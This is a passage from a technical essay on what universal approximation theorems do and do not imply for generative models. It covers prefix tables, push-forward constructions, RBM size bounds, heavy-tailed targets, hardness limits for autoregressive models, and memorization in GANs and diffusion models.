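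Suppose every next-symbol distribution is within total variation distance $\delta$ of the correct one, and we generate one string from the model and one from the target side by side. While the strings agree, we can couple the draws so that the next symbols differ with probability at most $\delta$. Over $T$ symbols, counting the end symbol, the strings differ with probability at most $T\delta$, so the two distributions over whole strings are within $T\delta$ of each other. To guarantee a total error of at most 0.01 for strings of 100 symbols, this bound requires each next-symbol distribution to be accurate to 0.0001.

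The maximum length also ensures that any choice of next-symbol probabilities defines a distribution over finite strings. Every such distribution has next-symbol probabilities, but without a maximum length, the converse can fail. For example, a model that always gives the end symbol zero probability never finishes a string.

Now suppose the target is the empirical distribution of three training sentences: "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "a dog ran". The chain rule produces this table:

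| Prefix | Next word |
|---|---|
| (start) | "the" ⅔, "a" ⅓ |
| the | "cat" 1 |
| the cat | "sat" ½, "ran" ½ |
| a | "dog" 1 |
| a dog | "ran" 1 |
| any complete sentence | end 1 |

A model with this table generates each training sentence a third of the time and never generates anything else. A neural network can store the table using one hidden unit per prefix. Each unit is a detector like those in the RBM, and its outgoing weights are nearly the logarithms of the probabilities in that prefix's row. The three-parameter model of the noisy copy was a table of the same kind, with rows for the empty prefix, 0 and 1.

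The prefix "the dog" has no row because it has probability zero under the target. The chain rule therefore doesn't define what should follow it, and the proof can use any next-word distribution there. But a softmax can't output exactly zero, so the network will occasionally generate "the dog". A reader would expect "ran" next, but the proof works equally well if the network continues with "cat", because what follows such a rare prefix hardly affects the distance to the target.

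Tewari notes that the table grows exponentially with the length of the context. Practical language models replace it with a network whose parameters are shared across all prefixes. The universality proof does not use this sharing.

### Sending noise onto samples

*A Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Neural Networks for Expressing Probability Distributions* (Lu and Lu, 2020) covers models that turn random noise into samples. The noise must have a probability density, as Gaussian noise does, and the target must not have too much probability far from the centre. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that there is a network whose push-forward is arbitrarily close to the target in Wasserstein distance and some other metrics.

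The proof begins by replacing the target with the empirical distribution of $N$ samples $y_1,\dots,y_N$ drawn from it. The average distance between the two shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. For any $N$, at least one set of samples gives a distance no larger than the average, so some set approximates the target closely when $N$ is large.

The rest of the proof sends noise exactly onto those samples. It uses a function of the form

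$$\varphi(x)=\max_{j}\,\left(y_j\cdot x+m_j\right),$$

where the $m_j$ are adjustable offsets. Each expression inside the maximum is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. In two dimensions its graph is a tilted plane, and $\varphi$ is the upper surface of all the planes together, a sort of faceted bowl. On the facet that belongs to plane $j$, the gradient of $\varphi$ is simply $y_j$. So the map $x\mapsto\nabla\varphi(x)$ sends every noise value under that facet to the sample $y_j$. Raising $m_j$ enlarges facet $j$ at the expense of the others, and some choice of offsets gives each facet exactly $1/N$ of the noise. Lu and Lu get this from the theory of optimal transport, which studies the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Their map has the lowest average squared distance between a noise value and its destination.

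A ReLU unit computes $\max(x,0)$. Since $\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, a ReLU network can find the largest of $N$ numbers by taking the maximum of each pair and repeating this on the results until one number remains, so it can compute $\varphi$ exactly.

Take three samples on a line, 1, 2 and 5, and noise uniform between 0 and 1. Each sample should receive a third of the noise, so the lines with slopes 1, 2 and 5 have to cross at ⅓ and ⅔. With $m_1=0$, the first crossing requires $m_2=-\tfrac13$, and the second requires $m_3=-\tfrac73$. This gives

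$$\varphi(x)=\max\left(x,\;2x-\tfrac13,\;5x-\tfrac73\right).$$

| Noise $x$ | Highest line | Slope, which is the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ⅓ | $x$ | 1 |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | $2x-\tfrac13$ | 2 |
| ⅔ to 1 | $5x-\tfrac73$ | 5 |

The same function can be written as the network $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac13)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac23)$. Its slope starts at 1, rises to 2 at the first switching point and rises to 5 at the second. Plotted against $x$, the slope is a staircase like Sutherland's, in which each step is a sample. With Gaussian noise, the switching points would move to about −0.43 and 0.43, but the outputs would still be 1, 2 and 5.

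A model that outputs the slope of a ReLU network has a finite list of possible outputs, whatever its weights, because the slope is constant on each of finitely many pieces. Using more samples makes the list longer, but it stays finite. If 3 isn't on the list, the model never outputs 3, even if the target is a smooth bell curve and 3 is a plausible value.

This construction requires only samples from the target distribution, so anyone could carry it out with real data. Applied to a training set of photographs, it would produce a generator that outputs training photographs at random.

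The proof uses the gradient of a network, whereas GAN generators output the sample directly, because an ordinary network is continuous and can't jump from 1 to 2 as the noise crosses ⅓. Lu and Lu point out that this limitation matters whenever the target has separate clusters and the noise has only one, which is common with images. The problem is minor for approximation, because an ordinary ReLU network can replace each jump with a steep ramp. If each ramp is 0.001 wide, 0.2% of the outputs land between the samples and the Wasserstein distance from the three-point distribution is 0.001.

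Flow-based models carry noise to data along a velocity field and never send two different noise values to the same output, so they cannot map a whole interval to one sample. Yang (2022), in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions*, notes that on a line they cannot approximate the function $-x$, because a flow preserves order. Flows can still approximate any distribution with finite variance, because moving one distribution onto another requires only certain maps, and Yang's proof uses just those that are gradients. *Point interpolation and distributional universality in flow-based generative models* (2026) approximates maps on the line with strictly increasing piecewise linear functions, each of which a flow with ReLU units can reproduce exactly. For the three samples 1, 2 and 5, such a function would rise very slowly near each sample value and steeply in between.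 Theorems about diffusion models often start by assuming an accurate score.

Other push-forward proofs store something coarser than samples. Perekrestenko, Eberhard and Bölcskei (2021), in *High-Dimensional Distribution Generation Through Deep Neural Networks*, approximate the target by a histogram, which is a table of bins and their probabilities. In one dimension the network stretches uniform noise so that each bin receives the right share. If the lower half of the interval from 0 to 1 should get three quarters of the probability, the function

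$$f(x)=\tfrac23x+\tfrac43\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x-\tfrac34\right)$$

does it: the noise from 0 to ¾ fills the lower half and the rest fills the upper half. For targets in many dimensions, the construction still starts from a single random number. It composes a zigzag function with itself, one layer at a time. Each layer doubles the number of zigzags, until the curve passes close to every point of the cube, and the network then spreads probability along the curve according to the bin table. Unlike Lu and Lu's model, this one produces values that are not in the table. But within a bin it knows nothing about the target, so it spreads probability evenly there.

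### Capacity to memorize

These proofs use tables because a theorem about every distribution can't rely on a pattern in the target, since some targets have none. An arbitrary distribution over strings of $n$ bits has $2^n-1$ independent numbers, and Montufar and Ay use that count to show that a universal belief network needs at least as many parameters. For histograms, Perekrestenko and colleagues find that the number of bits needed to encode their network equals the theoretical minimum for encoding the distribution. So for targets without structure, a network can't be much more compact than a table.

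Yang calls universal approximation unsurprising for models built on neural networks and writes that its significance is that "the models in general have the capacity for memorization". This follows however one proves the theorem, because the empirical distribution of the training set is itself a distribution, so a class that can approximate every distribution can approximate that one too.

An experiment in Le Roux and Bengio's paper illustrates how far the constructed network is from a useful one. Their data were strings of ten bits with one, two or three consecutive 1s on a background of 0s, or the reverse. There are 60 such strings, and they trained on 40 and kept 20 for testing. The construction in their theorem would use 40 hidden units, one for each training string. The other 984 strings would share the remaining probability equally, so each of the 20 test strings would be as unlikely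 as each of the 964 strings that break the pattern. The RBM they trained had only five hidden units, too few to give each training string its own.

Le Roux and Bengio called their constructions impractical because they may need as many hidden units as there are examples, which would "defy the purpose" of using RBMs as parts of a deep network that represents its data efficiently. A detector also needs very large weights to distinguish its string from neighbouring ones, and the proof gives no reason to expect gradient descent to produce one.

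The proof doesn't imply that training will memorize the data either, because a class that contains the table also contains approximations to the true target, as the theorem guarantees. For some simplified models, Yang proves that training passes close to the target before it turns towards the empirical distribution. That proof relies on a step-by-step analysis of gradient descent and on the assumption that the target suits the model, and the universality theorem provides neither.

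Recent proofs still commonly rely on stored cases. *From Distributions to Stochastic Processes* (2026) considers the task of mapping one distribution to another, such as today's distribution of prices to tomorrow's. The network it constructs summarizes the input distribution as a list of averages, then uses a softmax to assign probabilities to a fixed, finite list of output points. The theorem is about this network, which few people would choose to train. The paper notes that practical models may have richer decoders, but that "their approximation properties require separate justification".

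### Constructions that exploit structure

Some proofs do better because they cover a narrower family of targets. Suppose the target is the uniform distribution over $n$-bit strings with an even number of 1s. Any two of these strings differ in at least two bits, so Montufar and Ay's pairing construction still needs a hidden unit for nearly every string. With three bits there are four such strings, and the construction uses three hidden units. Montúfar shows that an RBM with two hidden units can't give high probability to the four even strings and low probability to the four odd ones, so three is the minimum.

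For long strings, however, *On the Representational Efficiency of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* shows that an RBM can efficiently compute any function that depends only on the number of 1s, such as whether that number is even. Here, the function an RBM computes is the logarithm of the mass it assigns to each string. The result relies on the fact that the target doesn't depend on the order of the bits, which a proof for every distribution could not assume.

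An autoregressive model can sometimes use a short rule instead of a prefix table. For the uniform distribution over 100-bit strings with an even number of 1s, the table has more than $10^{30}$ rows. The model can produce the same distribution by choosing each of the first 99 bits with a fair coin flip, using one bit of memory to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and ending with a 1 if it is and a 0 otherwise.

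For push-forward models, the structure can be a continuous map from noise to data. *Universal Time Series Generation with Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) considers targets of the form $f(z)$, where $z$ is noise from a closed and bounded region and $f$ is continuous. If a network $g$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere on that region, feeding the same noise to both pairs each sample from one distribution with a sample from the other at most $\varepsilon$ away. The two distributions are therefore within $\varepsilon$ of each other in Wasserstein distance, even in a stricter version that counts the largest distance any sample travels instead of the average. This argument needs only the classical theorem about functions and doesn't use a list of samples.

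Applying the classical theorem may also produce a table, because a staircase network for $f$ stores values of $f$. How small the network can be depends on $f$. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target is uniform between 0 and 2, then $f(x)=2x$ and a single weight is enough. Lu and Lu's construction from 1,000 samples of the same target would store 1,000 numbers and output only those numbers. A large ordinary network can represent $2x$ exactly and approximate the thousand-step staircase as closely as we like.

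## What "any distribution" leaves out: size, measure of closeness and tails

Universality theorems let the network grow as the permitted error shrinks, so a theorem about "any distribution" can imply little about a network of practical size. These theorems also fix a measure of closeness, and many exclude targets with very frequent extreme values.

### How large a universal model must be

Montúfar explains that a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) can approximate every distribution over strings of $n$ bits if it has $2^{n-1}-1$ hidden units, but not if it has fewer than $2^n/(n+1)-1$. For strings of 10 bits, 511 hidden units are enough and at least 93 are necessary. An earlier theorem by Le Roux and Bengio gave $2^n+1$ units as sufficient, or 1,025 for 10 bits, according to *Discrete Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Montúfar and Morton, 2013).

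The lower bound comes from counting parameters. An RBM with $n$ visible and $m$ hidden units has $(n+1)(m+1)-1$ parameters to match the $2^n-1$ independent probabilities of a distribution over $n$-bit strings. With 92 hidden units, a ten-bit RBM has 1,022 parameters for 1,023 probabilities, one too few. Its model class is then like a surface in a room, which has no volume and stays some distance away from most points. (A curve can wind through a square so densely that it comes arbitrarily close to every point, so counting alone is not quite a proof. RBMs cannot do this, because their probabilities are ratios of polynomials in the exponentials of the weights.)

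Having more parameters than independent probabilities does not guarantee universality either. The RBM with two hidden units that fails on the even three-bit strings has 11 parameters for seven independent probabilities, but its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that target is always at least half a bit.

For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, the lower bound is about $10^{233}$ hidden units. The observable universe has around $10^{80}$ atoms.

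Other architectures have the same problem. Suppose a network has $P$ weights of 16 bits each, and therefore at most $2^{16P}$ settings. There are about $2^N$ ways to choose half of $N$ possible images, and each choice defines a uniform distribution. One setting of the weights can be within a total variation distance of 0.1 of at most about $2^{0.72N}$ of these distributions. Approximating all of them this closely therefore takes at least $2^{0.28N}$ settings, which requires roughly $N/58$ weights. For $N=2^{784}$, this is more than $10^{234}$ weights.

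Neural networks are universal approximators only as an endless series of larger and larger model classes, taken together. No class in that series that fits on a computer is universal, and that includes the class of every image or language model that anyone has trained.

A class too small to be universal may still have a weak guarantee. Montúfar reviews a bound on the divergence between an RBM and the worst possible target. With $n$ visible units and $2^k-1$ hidden units, the bound is $n-k-1$ bits, so roughly doubling the number of hidden units lowers it by one bit. For the 784-pixel images, the bound is 783 bits with no hidden units and 773 bits with 1,023. Montúfar adds that the average divergence over randomly drawn targets is much lower than the worst case. But the distribution of photographs is not a randomly drawn target, so neither the worst case nor the average predicts how well an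 RBM can model it.

### Close in which distance?

Lu and Lu bound the number of samples that their push-forward network must store to come within $\varepsilon$ of a target in $d$ dimensions. For three or more dimensions, the bound in Wasserstein distance is $(C/\varepsilon)^d$, where $C$ depends on the target's third moment (the average cubed distance from the origin). For another measure of closeness, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the bound is $C/\varepsilon^2$, with a different constant. For 784-pixel images, halving the error multiplies the Wasserstein bound by $2^{784}$ and the MMD bound by 4.

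The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is the largest difference between a test function's averages under them, taken over all test functions of limited size and roughness. A kernel, which is a measure of similarity such as $k(x,y)=e^{-|x-y|^2/2}$, determines which test functions are allowed.

The bounds differ because a small Wasserstein distance requires nearly everything the target produces to lie near a stored sample, and filling a $d$-dimensional region with points $\varepsilon$ apart takes about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ points. A small MMD only requires the samples to give the right averages, and the error of an average over $N$ random samples shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ in any number of dimensions.

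With the kernel above, the average squared MMD between a target and $N$ random samples from it is at most $1/N$. So for any distribution of images, some list of 10,000 images has an MMD of at most 0.01 from it. A generator that outputs only those 10,000 images would meet that standard.

The MMD can also be small between very different distributions. Two images of random noise, with 784 independent pixel values between 0 and 1, have a squared distance of about 131, so their similarity under this kernel is about $e^{-65}$. If two random photographs are usually very dissimilar on the same scale, the MMD between photographs and noise is almost zero. A wider kernel would distinguish them, but Lu and Lu's bound is the same for every kernel with the same maximum. They avoid exponential growth in their MMD result by proving a weaker kind of closeness.

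Under some measures of closeness, the error never shrinks, however large the network. *On the capacity of deep generative networks for approximating distributions* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2021) considers a ReLU network that turns a single random number between 0 and 1 into a point in the plane. The target is the uniform distribution on a circle of radius 1. The network's output always lies on straight line segments, which meet the circle in finitely many points, so the total variation distance is always 1, its maximum, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Yet a network that traces a 100-sided polygon can achieve a Wasserstein distance of at most about 0.0005, because its samples need to move no further than that to match the target.

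Yang and colleagues conclude that Wasserstein distance and MMD are better suited to judging generated samples, but that depends on the purpose. The polygon would look right on a plot, but a discriminator that computes $x^2+y^2$ could identify practically every generated point. The usual training loss differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence only by a constant, so a proof of approximation in Wasserstein distance does not imply that any network in the class has a good loss.

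### Light tails from Gaussian noise

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian or exponential distribution. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. Out of 10,000 draws from its two-dimensional version, about 100 land more than 100 units from the centre and about 10 land more than 1,000 units away.

Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, prove that an ordinary network cannot turn Gaussian noise into such a distribution exactly. They assume finitely many layers and units, finite weights, and activation functions with bounded slope, such as the ReLU. Such a network $f$ is Lipschitz, which means that moving the noise by a distance $r$ moves the output by at most $Lr$ for some constant $L$. For standard Gaussian noise $z$ and a single output, the chance of landing far from the mean satisfies

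$$\Pr\left(|f(z)-\mathbb{E}f(z)|\ge t\right)\le 2e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}.$$

If $L=10$, an output is more than 100 away from the mean with probability below $10^{-21}$, whereas a one-dimensional Cauchy variable is more than 100 away from its centre with probability 0.6%.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The noise values that give an output at or below the median have a total probability of at least one half. Any noise value that gives an output more than $t$ above the median must be more than $t/L$ away from all of them. The inequality shows that, among all sets with probability one half, a half-space leaves the most probability beyond any given distance. So the probability that the output exceeds its median by more than $t$ is at most the probability that a single Gaussian variable exceeds $t/L$. The same argument works below the median, and the bound doesn't depend on the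 number of noise dimensions.

*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) credits Jaini and colleagues (2020) with an earlier theorem that Lipschitz maps keep light tails light. Tam and Dunson extend their own result to diffusion models by joining the starting noise and the noise from every later step into one long Gaussian vector. The finished sample is a Lipschitz function of that vector, but its Lipschitz constant is the product of the constants for the individual steps and can be very large. A thousand steps that each stretch distances by 1% give a constant of about 21,000, so the bound is uninformative unless $t$ is even larger.

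They also trained networks on heavy-tailed data. On 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, GANs of several depths and a diffusion model matched the centre well but produced no outliers. A variational autoencoder did not converge, even at very low learning rates. They then trained a GAN on 4,096 days of S&P 500 and Dow Jones returns from 2008 to 2024. It reproduced the correlation between the indices, but its returns were much more concentrated than the real ones.

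The theorem alone cannot explain these failures. Any 10,000 points fit inside a bounded region, and a ReLU network with steep ramps can output practically all of them at random, including the outliers. That network has light tails in the theorem's sense, because it never produces anything beyond its farthest stored point. But 10,000 samples from it would look as heavy-tailed as the training data. So if the networks were large enough, the class contained some that would have passed the test, but training did not produce them.

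### Why this does not contradict universality

Lu and Lu's size bound in Wasserstein distance requires a finite third moment, so it excludes the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. The Wasserstein distance between the Cauchy distribution and any light-tailed distribution is infinite, so no Lipschitz network fed Gaussian noise can approximate the Cauchy distribution in that distance.

In total variation, the same target can be approximated as closely as we like. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, the function $\tan\left(\pi(\Phi(z)-\tfrac12)\right)$ turns Gaussian noise into an exact one-dimensional Cauchy variable. Its slope is unbounded, so it isn't Lipschitz, but cutting off its values at $-T$ and $T$ makes it Lipschitz. The distribution it then produces is at a total variation distance of about $2/(\pi T)$ from the Cauchy distribution, which is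 0.6% for $T=100$ and 0.06% for $T=1000$. A ReLU network can approximate the cut-off function closely enough to add very little error.

Both theorems can hold because of the order of their quantifiers. For any error above zero, some network comes that close to the Cauchy distribution in total variation, but every network produces too few extreme values beyond some distance, which depends on the network.

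Lu and Lu's Wasserstein bound covers heavy-tailed distributions that have a finite third moment, such as Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, because their extreme values are too rare to add much to the distance. Lu and Lu's MMD bound has no moment condition and covers even the Cauchy distribution, because a bounded test function limits an outlier's influence however far away it is.

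Tam and Dunson say their theorem debunks the belief that large enough networks can sample from any continuous target with arbitrarily small error. That belief is false if error includes the shape of the far tail, as it would for an insurer, but true if error means total variation or MMD.

Steep slopes may be part of why training fails. The cut-off function has a maximum slope of about 300 for $T=100$ and about 3,700 for $T=1000$. Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, show that the steepness comes from the target, not the architecture. For standard Gaussian noise and one output, the mean squared slope of any reasonably regular map is at least the variance of the output, whether or not the map is Lipschitz. If the output only approximates the target, to within $\varepsilon$ in a Wasserstein distance based on squared distances,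 the root-mean-square slope is still at least the target's standard deviation minus $\varepsilon$.

Separate clusters also require a steep map, even when the tails are light. For two equal Gaussian clusters centred at $-a$ and $a$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the increasing map from Gaussian noise has slope $\sigma e^{a^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ midway between the clusters. With $a=1$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the slope is about 54,000. Steep maps magnify rounding errors, so a model that can express them may be numerically unstable. In the paper's experiments, flow-based models badly underestimated the tails of one target and missed one of the two clusters in another. This analysis does not apply to large language models, because they do not work by passing noise through such a map.

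One remedy is to start from heavy-tailed noise. If the noise is Cauchy, a network that returns its input reproduces the Cauchy distribution with a slope of 1. Shariatian and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gaussian noise in diffusion models with stable noise, a family that includes the Cauchy distribution. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) raises the question of whether such noise also makes learning harder. *Annealed Lévy Diffusion via Gaussian Surrogate Reverse Dynamics* (2026) varies the noise over the process, using heavy tails for exploration and Gaussian noise for refinement. Some targets don't need heavy-tailed noise. *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026) finds that ordinary Gaussian diffusion is statistically robust when the target's density decays exponentially. Many flow-based methods exist for heavier tails, but *Generalizing Score-based generative models for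 Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) points out that researchers have validated most of them only on low-dimensional toy data.

Tam, Liu and colleagues propose changing the output instead, for problems where the target density is known up to a constant. The network learns to produce $y$, and the final sample is $s\sinh y$ for a fixed scale $s$. Since $\sinh$ grows exponentially, the network only has to produce exponential tails.

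### When the next symbol is hard to compute

Language models produce symbols from a finite list, so the question of tails does not arise in this form. By the chain rule, an autoregressive model with the right next-symbol probabilities can represent any distribution over strings of limited length. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) ask whether a model of reasonable size can compute those probabilities. They call a model compact if its parameter count grows at most polynomially with string length, and they also require it to run in polynomial time.

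The argument uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. In a simplified version, every string consists of a formula and then an assignment that makes it true, such as "($A_1$ or not $A_2$ or $A_3$) and ($A_1$ or not $A_4$)" followed by 1101. Checking a finished string is easy. But after the formula and the first few values, the next value can be 1 only if some satisfying assignment starts with those values and then a 1. Anyone with the exact next-symbol probabilities could therefore find a satisfying assignment for a satisfiable formula by choosing, at each step, a value with positive probability.

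Satisfiability is NP-complete, and computer scientists widely believe that no polynomial-time method can solve it, even with a polynomial amount of stored advice for each input length. A model's parameters are advice of this kind. If the belief is right, no compact autoregressive model has the correct probabilities, however much data and computation go into training it.

This argument rules out exact probabilities, but a model might make errors only on rare, difficult formulas. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove a limit on average performance, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Under this assumption, a fast program can sample from some distributions on which every efficient autoregressive model has an excess log loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the string.

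We can build such a distribution from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into $2k$ bits that no efficient method can tell from coin flips. Each string is the $2k$ stretched bits followed by the seed. The string contains only $k$ bits of randomness, but an efficient left-to-right model can do no better than guess the first $2k$ bits, so its loss is about $k$ bits too high. If the seed came first, an efficient model could treat it as coin flips and then compute the rest.

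Lin and colleagues compare autoregressive models with three alternatives, each of which gives up something:

| Model family | Compact? | Quick to score a given string? | Quick to sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | yes | yes | yes |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no |
| Autoregressive with hidden symbols | yes | no | yes |
| Lookup table | no | yes | yes |

An energy-based model, such as an RBM, gives each string a score, and the scores need not add up to 1, so it can score the strings in the satisfiability example correctly by checking each assignment. A model with hidden symbols generates extra symbols that are not part of the final string. For the pseudorandom strings, it could generate the seed as hidden symbols before the string.

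### The reply from structured data

Nobody needs a model of every distribution, so these limits may not matter in practice. Real images and texts have structure, and a model class might plausibly approximate structured targets at a reasonable size. But this relies on an assumption about some targets instead of a theorem about all of them, and the assumption has to address the particular limit in question.

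Low dimension is one such assumption. Photographs may occupy a thin, curved part of the space of pixel values, as a sheet of paper does in a room. Yang and colleagues cover nearly all of a distribution's probability with small balls, and define its intrinsic dimension by how quickly the number of balls needed grows as the balls shrink. They prove that, for a target of intrinsic dimension just below $s$ and large enough networks, the Wasserstein error falls at least as fast as the number of parameters to the power $-1/s$. With $s=10$, halving the guaranteed error takes about 1,000 times as many parameters, instead of $2^{784}$ times. They still assume that certain moments are finite, so low dimension does not remove the problem of tails.

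The forum post *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* emphasizes smoothness and hierarchy. Smoothness alone may not be enough. A theorem Andrew Barron proved in 1993 bounds the number of hidden units needed in terms of how much the target function oscillates, but that quantity can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A hierarchical function combines simpler functions that each have few inputs. An arbitrary yes-or-no function of 784 binary pixels needs a table with $2^{784}$ entries. If the function instead combines pixels two at a time, then combines the results in the same way until one remains, it needs 783 tables with four entries each, or 3,132 entries in total. According to the post, applying such results to real data requires assumptions about the world that the theorems do not justify.

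A short description of the target is not enough either. The pseudorandom strings are highly structured in the sense that a few lines of code can generate them, yet no efficient autoregressive model comes close to their distribution. For a language model, the useful assumption is that a network of moderate size can compute good next-symbol probabilities from the preceding text. This is premise (3) of the argument from universality to capability. The universality theorem holds whether or not it is true, so support for the premise has to come from studying language and trained models.

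## Why the lowest training loss does not pick out the target distribution

Even a network large enough to approximate the target learns about it only through a finite training set and a loss computed from that set. In a GAN, a distribution far from the target can come very close to the best possible loss. In a diffusion model, the empirical distribution alone attains the lowest training loss, so a network that minimized the loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images.

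### What a discriminator of limited size misses

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs together with a proof that only the target minimizes their loss. Write $r(x)$ for the density of real images, $g(x)$ for the density of generated ones, and $D(x)$ for the probability that the discriminator gives to $x$ being real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise

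$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

and adjusts the generator to lower it. Each image contributes $r(x)\log D(x)+g(x)\log(1-D(x))$, which is largest at $D(x)=r(x)/(r(x)+g(x))$. With this best discriminator, the whole expression equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of $r$ and $g$ from their equal mixture. The divergence is zero only when $g=r$.

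The proof assumes that the discriminator can be any function, and it averages over the target distribution $r$ itself. With a finite training set, the empirical distribution replaces $r$, and the same proof shows that the empirical distribution is the unique minimizer. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges on the target if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and each step changes the distribution $g$ directly. They acknowledged that theory gives no such guarantee for real training, which changes the generator's weights instead.

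A generator that memorizes a finite training set can fit it better than one that matches the target distribution exactly. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a Gaussian in many dimensions whose samples all lie at a distance of about 1 from the centre. Two independent samples are then about 1.4 apart, so a new sample is far from every training sample unless the training set is extremely large. As a result, the Wasserstein distance between a generator's samples and the training set is more than 1 if the generator matches the target exactly, and practically 0 if it memorizes the training set.

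Real discriminators have limited size, which avoids this problem but creates another. For a discriminator with $p$ parameters, Arora and colleagues prove that about

$$m\approx\frac{p\log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

random images from the target are enough to stand in for all of it, leaving aside constants. No discriminator of that size can have average outputs on the $m$ images and on the target that differ by more than $\varepsilon$. For a single discriminator, this is the usual accuracy of an average over many samples. To cover all discriminators at once, the proof uses the fact that small changes to the parameters barely change the output, so a finite grid of parameter settings represents every discriminator. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $p$, and the chance of a bad average shrinks exponentially with $m\varepsilon^2$, so $m$ has to grow slightly faster than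 $p$.

A generator that outputs only those $m$ images therefore comes within about $\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss. These images need not be training images, so comparing samples with the training set may not reveal the problem. Giving the discriminator more real images does not help either, because the problem comes from its limited size. The maximum mean discrepancy has the same weakness, because a list of 10,000 images can come close to any distribution of images under it.

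At an equilibrium, neither network can gain by changing its weights. A game between two single networks may have no equilibrium, just as no single move in rock-paper-scissors is safe. Arora and colleagues use the same counting argument to prove that an approximate equilibrium exists if the generator has roughly $p^2$ parameters, ignoring logarithms. In their construction, the generator randomly picks one of many small networks, each of which outputs practically one image, and the discriminator always answers ½. This generator is another lookup table, and the theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find the equilibrium.

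### The birthday test

The theorem shows that a generator with few distinct outputs could escape detection, but training might still avoid such generators. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested this using the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs. Similarly, if a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, a batch of $s$ samples contains a duplicate with probability of about

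$$1-e^{-s^2/(2N)},$$

which reaches one half at $s\approx1.18\sqrt N$. Arora and Zhang generated batches of images, let a program select the 20 most similar pairs in each, and judged by eye whether any pair showed the same image.

"Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution? An Empirical Study" reports tests of GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a standard design and a variant that mixed three generators, batches of about 400 generated faces contained duplicates at least half the time. The paper uses the square of the batch size as an upper estimate of how many distinct faces a GAN can produce. That gives about 160,000, fewer than the training set contains. (The birthday-problem formula gives about 115,000.) A third design, which also trains an encoder, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests up to a million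 distinct faces. The duplicates were not simply copies of training photographs, so the GANs had learned to produce a limited collection of new faces.

These estimates assume that the outputs are about equally likely. If one face had a probability of 10%, a batch of 20 would contain it at least twice about 61% of the time, no matter how many other faces the generator could produce. Producing one face that often would also be a serious failure, though. The test also needs sharp images, and Arora and Zhang could not apply it to a variational autoencoder because its faces were too blurry to compare.

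Enlarging only the discriminator raised the estimated number of distinct faces roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size, until the estimate levelled off. This fits the theorem's dependence on $p$, but the theorem does not explain why the number was so low. For a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula for $m$ gives about 1.6 billion images, so the theorem does not guarantee that 160,000 would be enough to escape detection.

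### The score that minimizes the diffusion loss

Diffusion models have no discriminator to evade. Training adds Gaussian noise to a training image $y_i$, and the network estimates the clean image from the noisy one. In one common version, the loss at noise level $\sigma$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_z\,\lVert f(y_i+\sigma z)-y_i\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $f$ is the network. The estimate $f(x)$ also gives the score, which is $(f(x)-x)/\sigma^2$.

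To find the minimizer, consider one noisy image $x$. It could have come from any of the $n$ training images, and by Bayes' rule the probability that it came from $y_i$ is

$$w_i(x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-y_j\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)}}.$$

The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible answers, so the best network computes a weighted average of the training images $y_i$, given by $f^*(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) explains that at very high noise all the weights are equal, so $f^*(x)$ is the plain average of the training images, while at very low noise $f^*(x)$ is the training image nearest to $x$.

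Suppose each image is a single number, and the training set is 1, 2 and 5. For a noisy value of 3, the best estimates are:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 5 | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 2.66 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Generation lowers $\sigma$ gradually to zero. In its deterministic version, the sample follows

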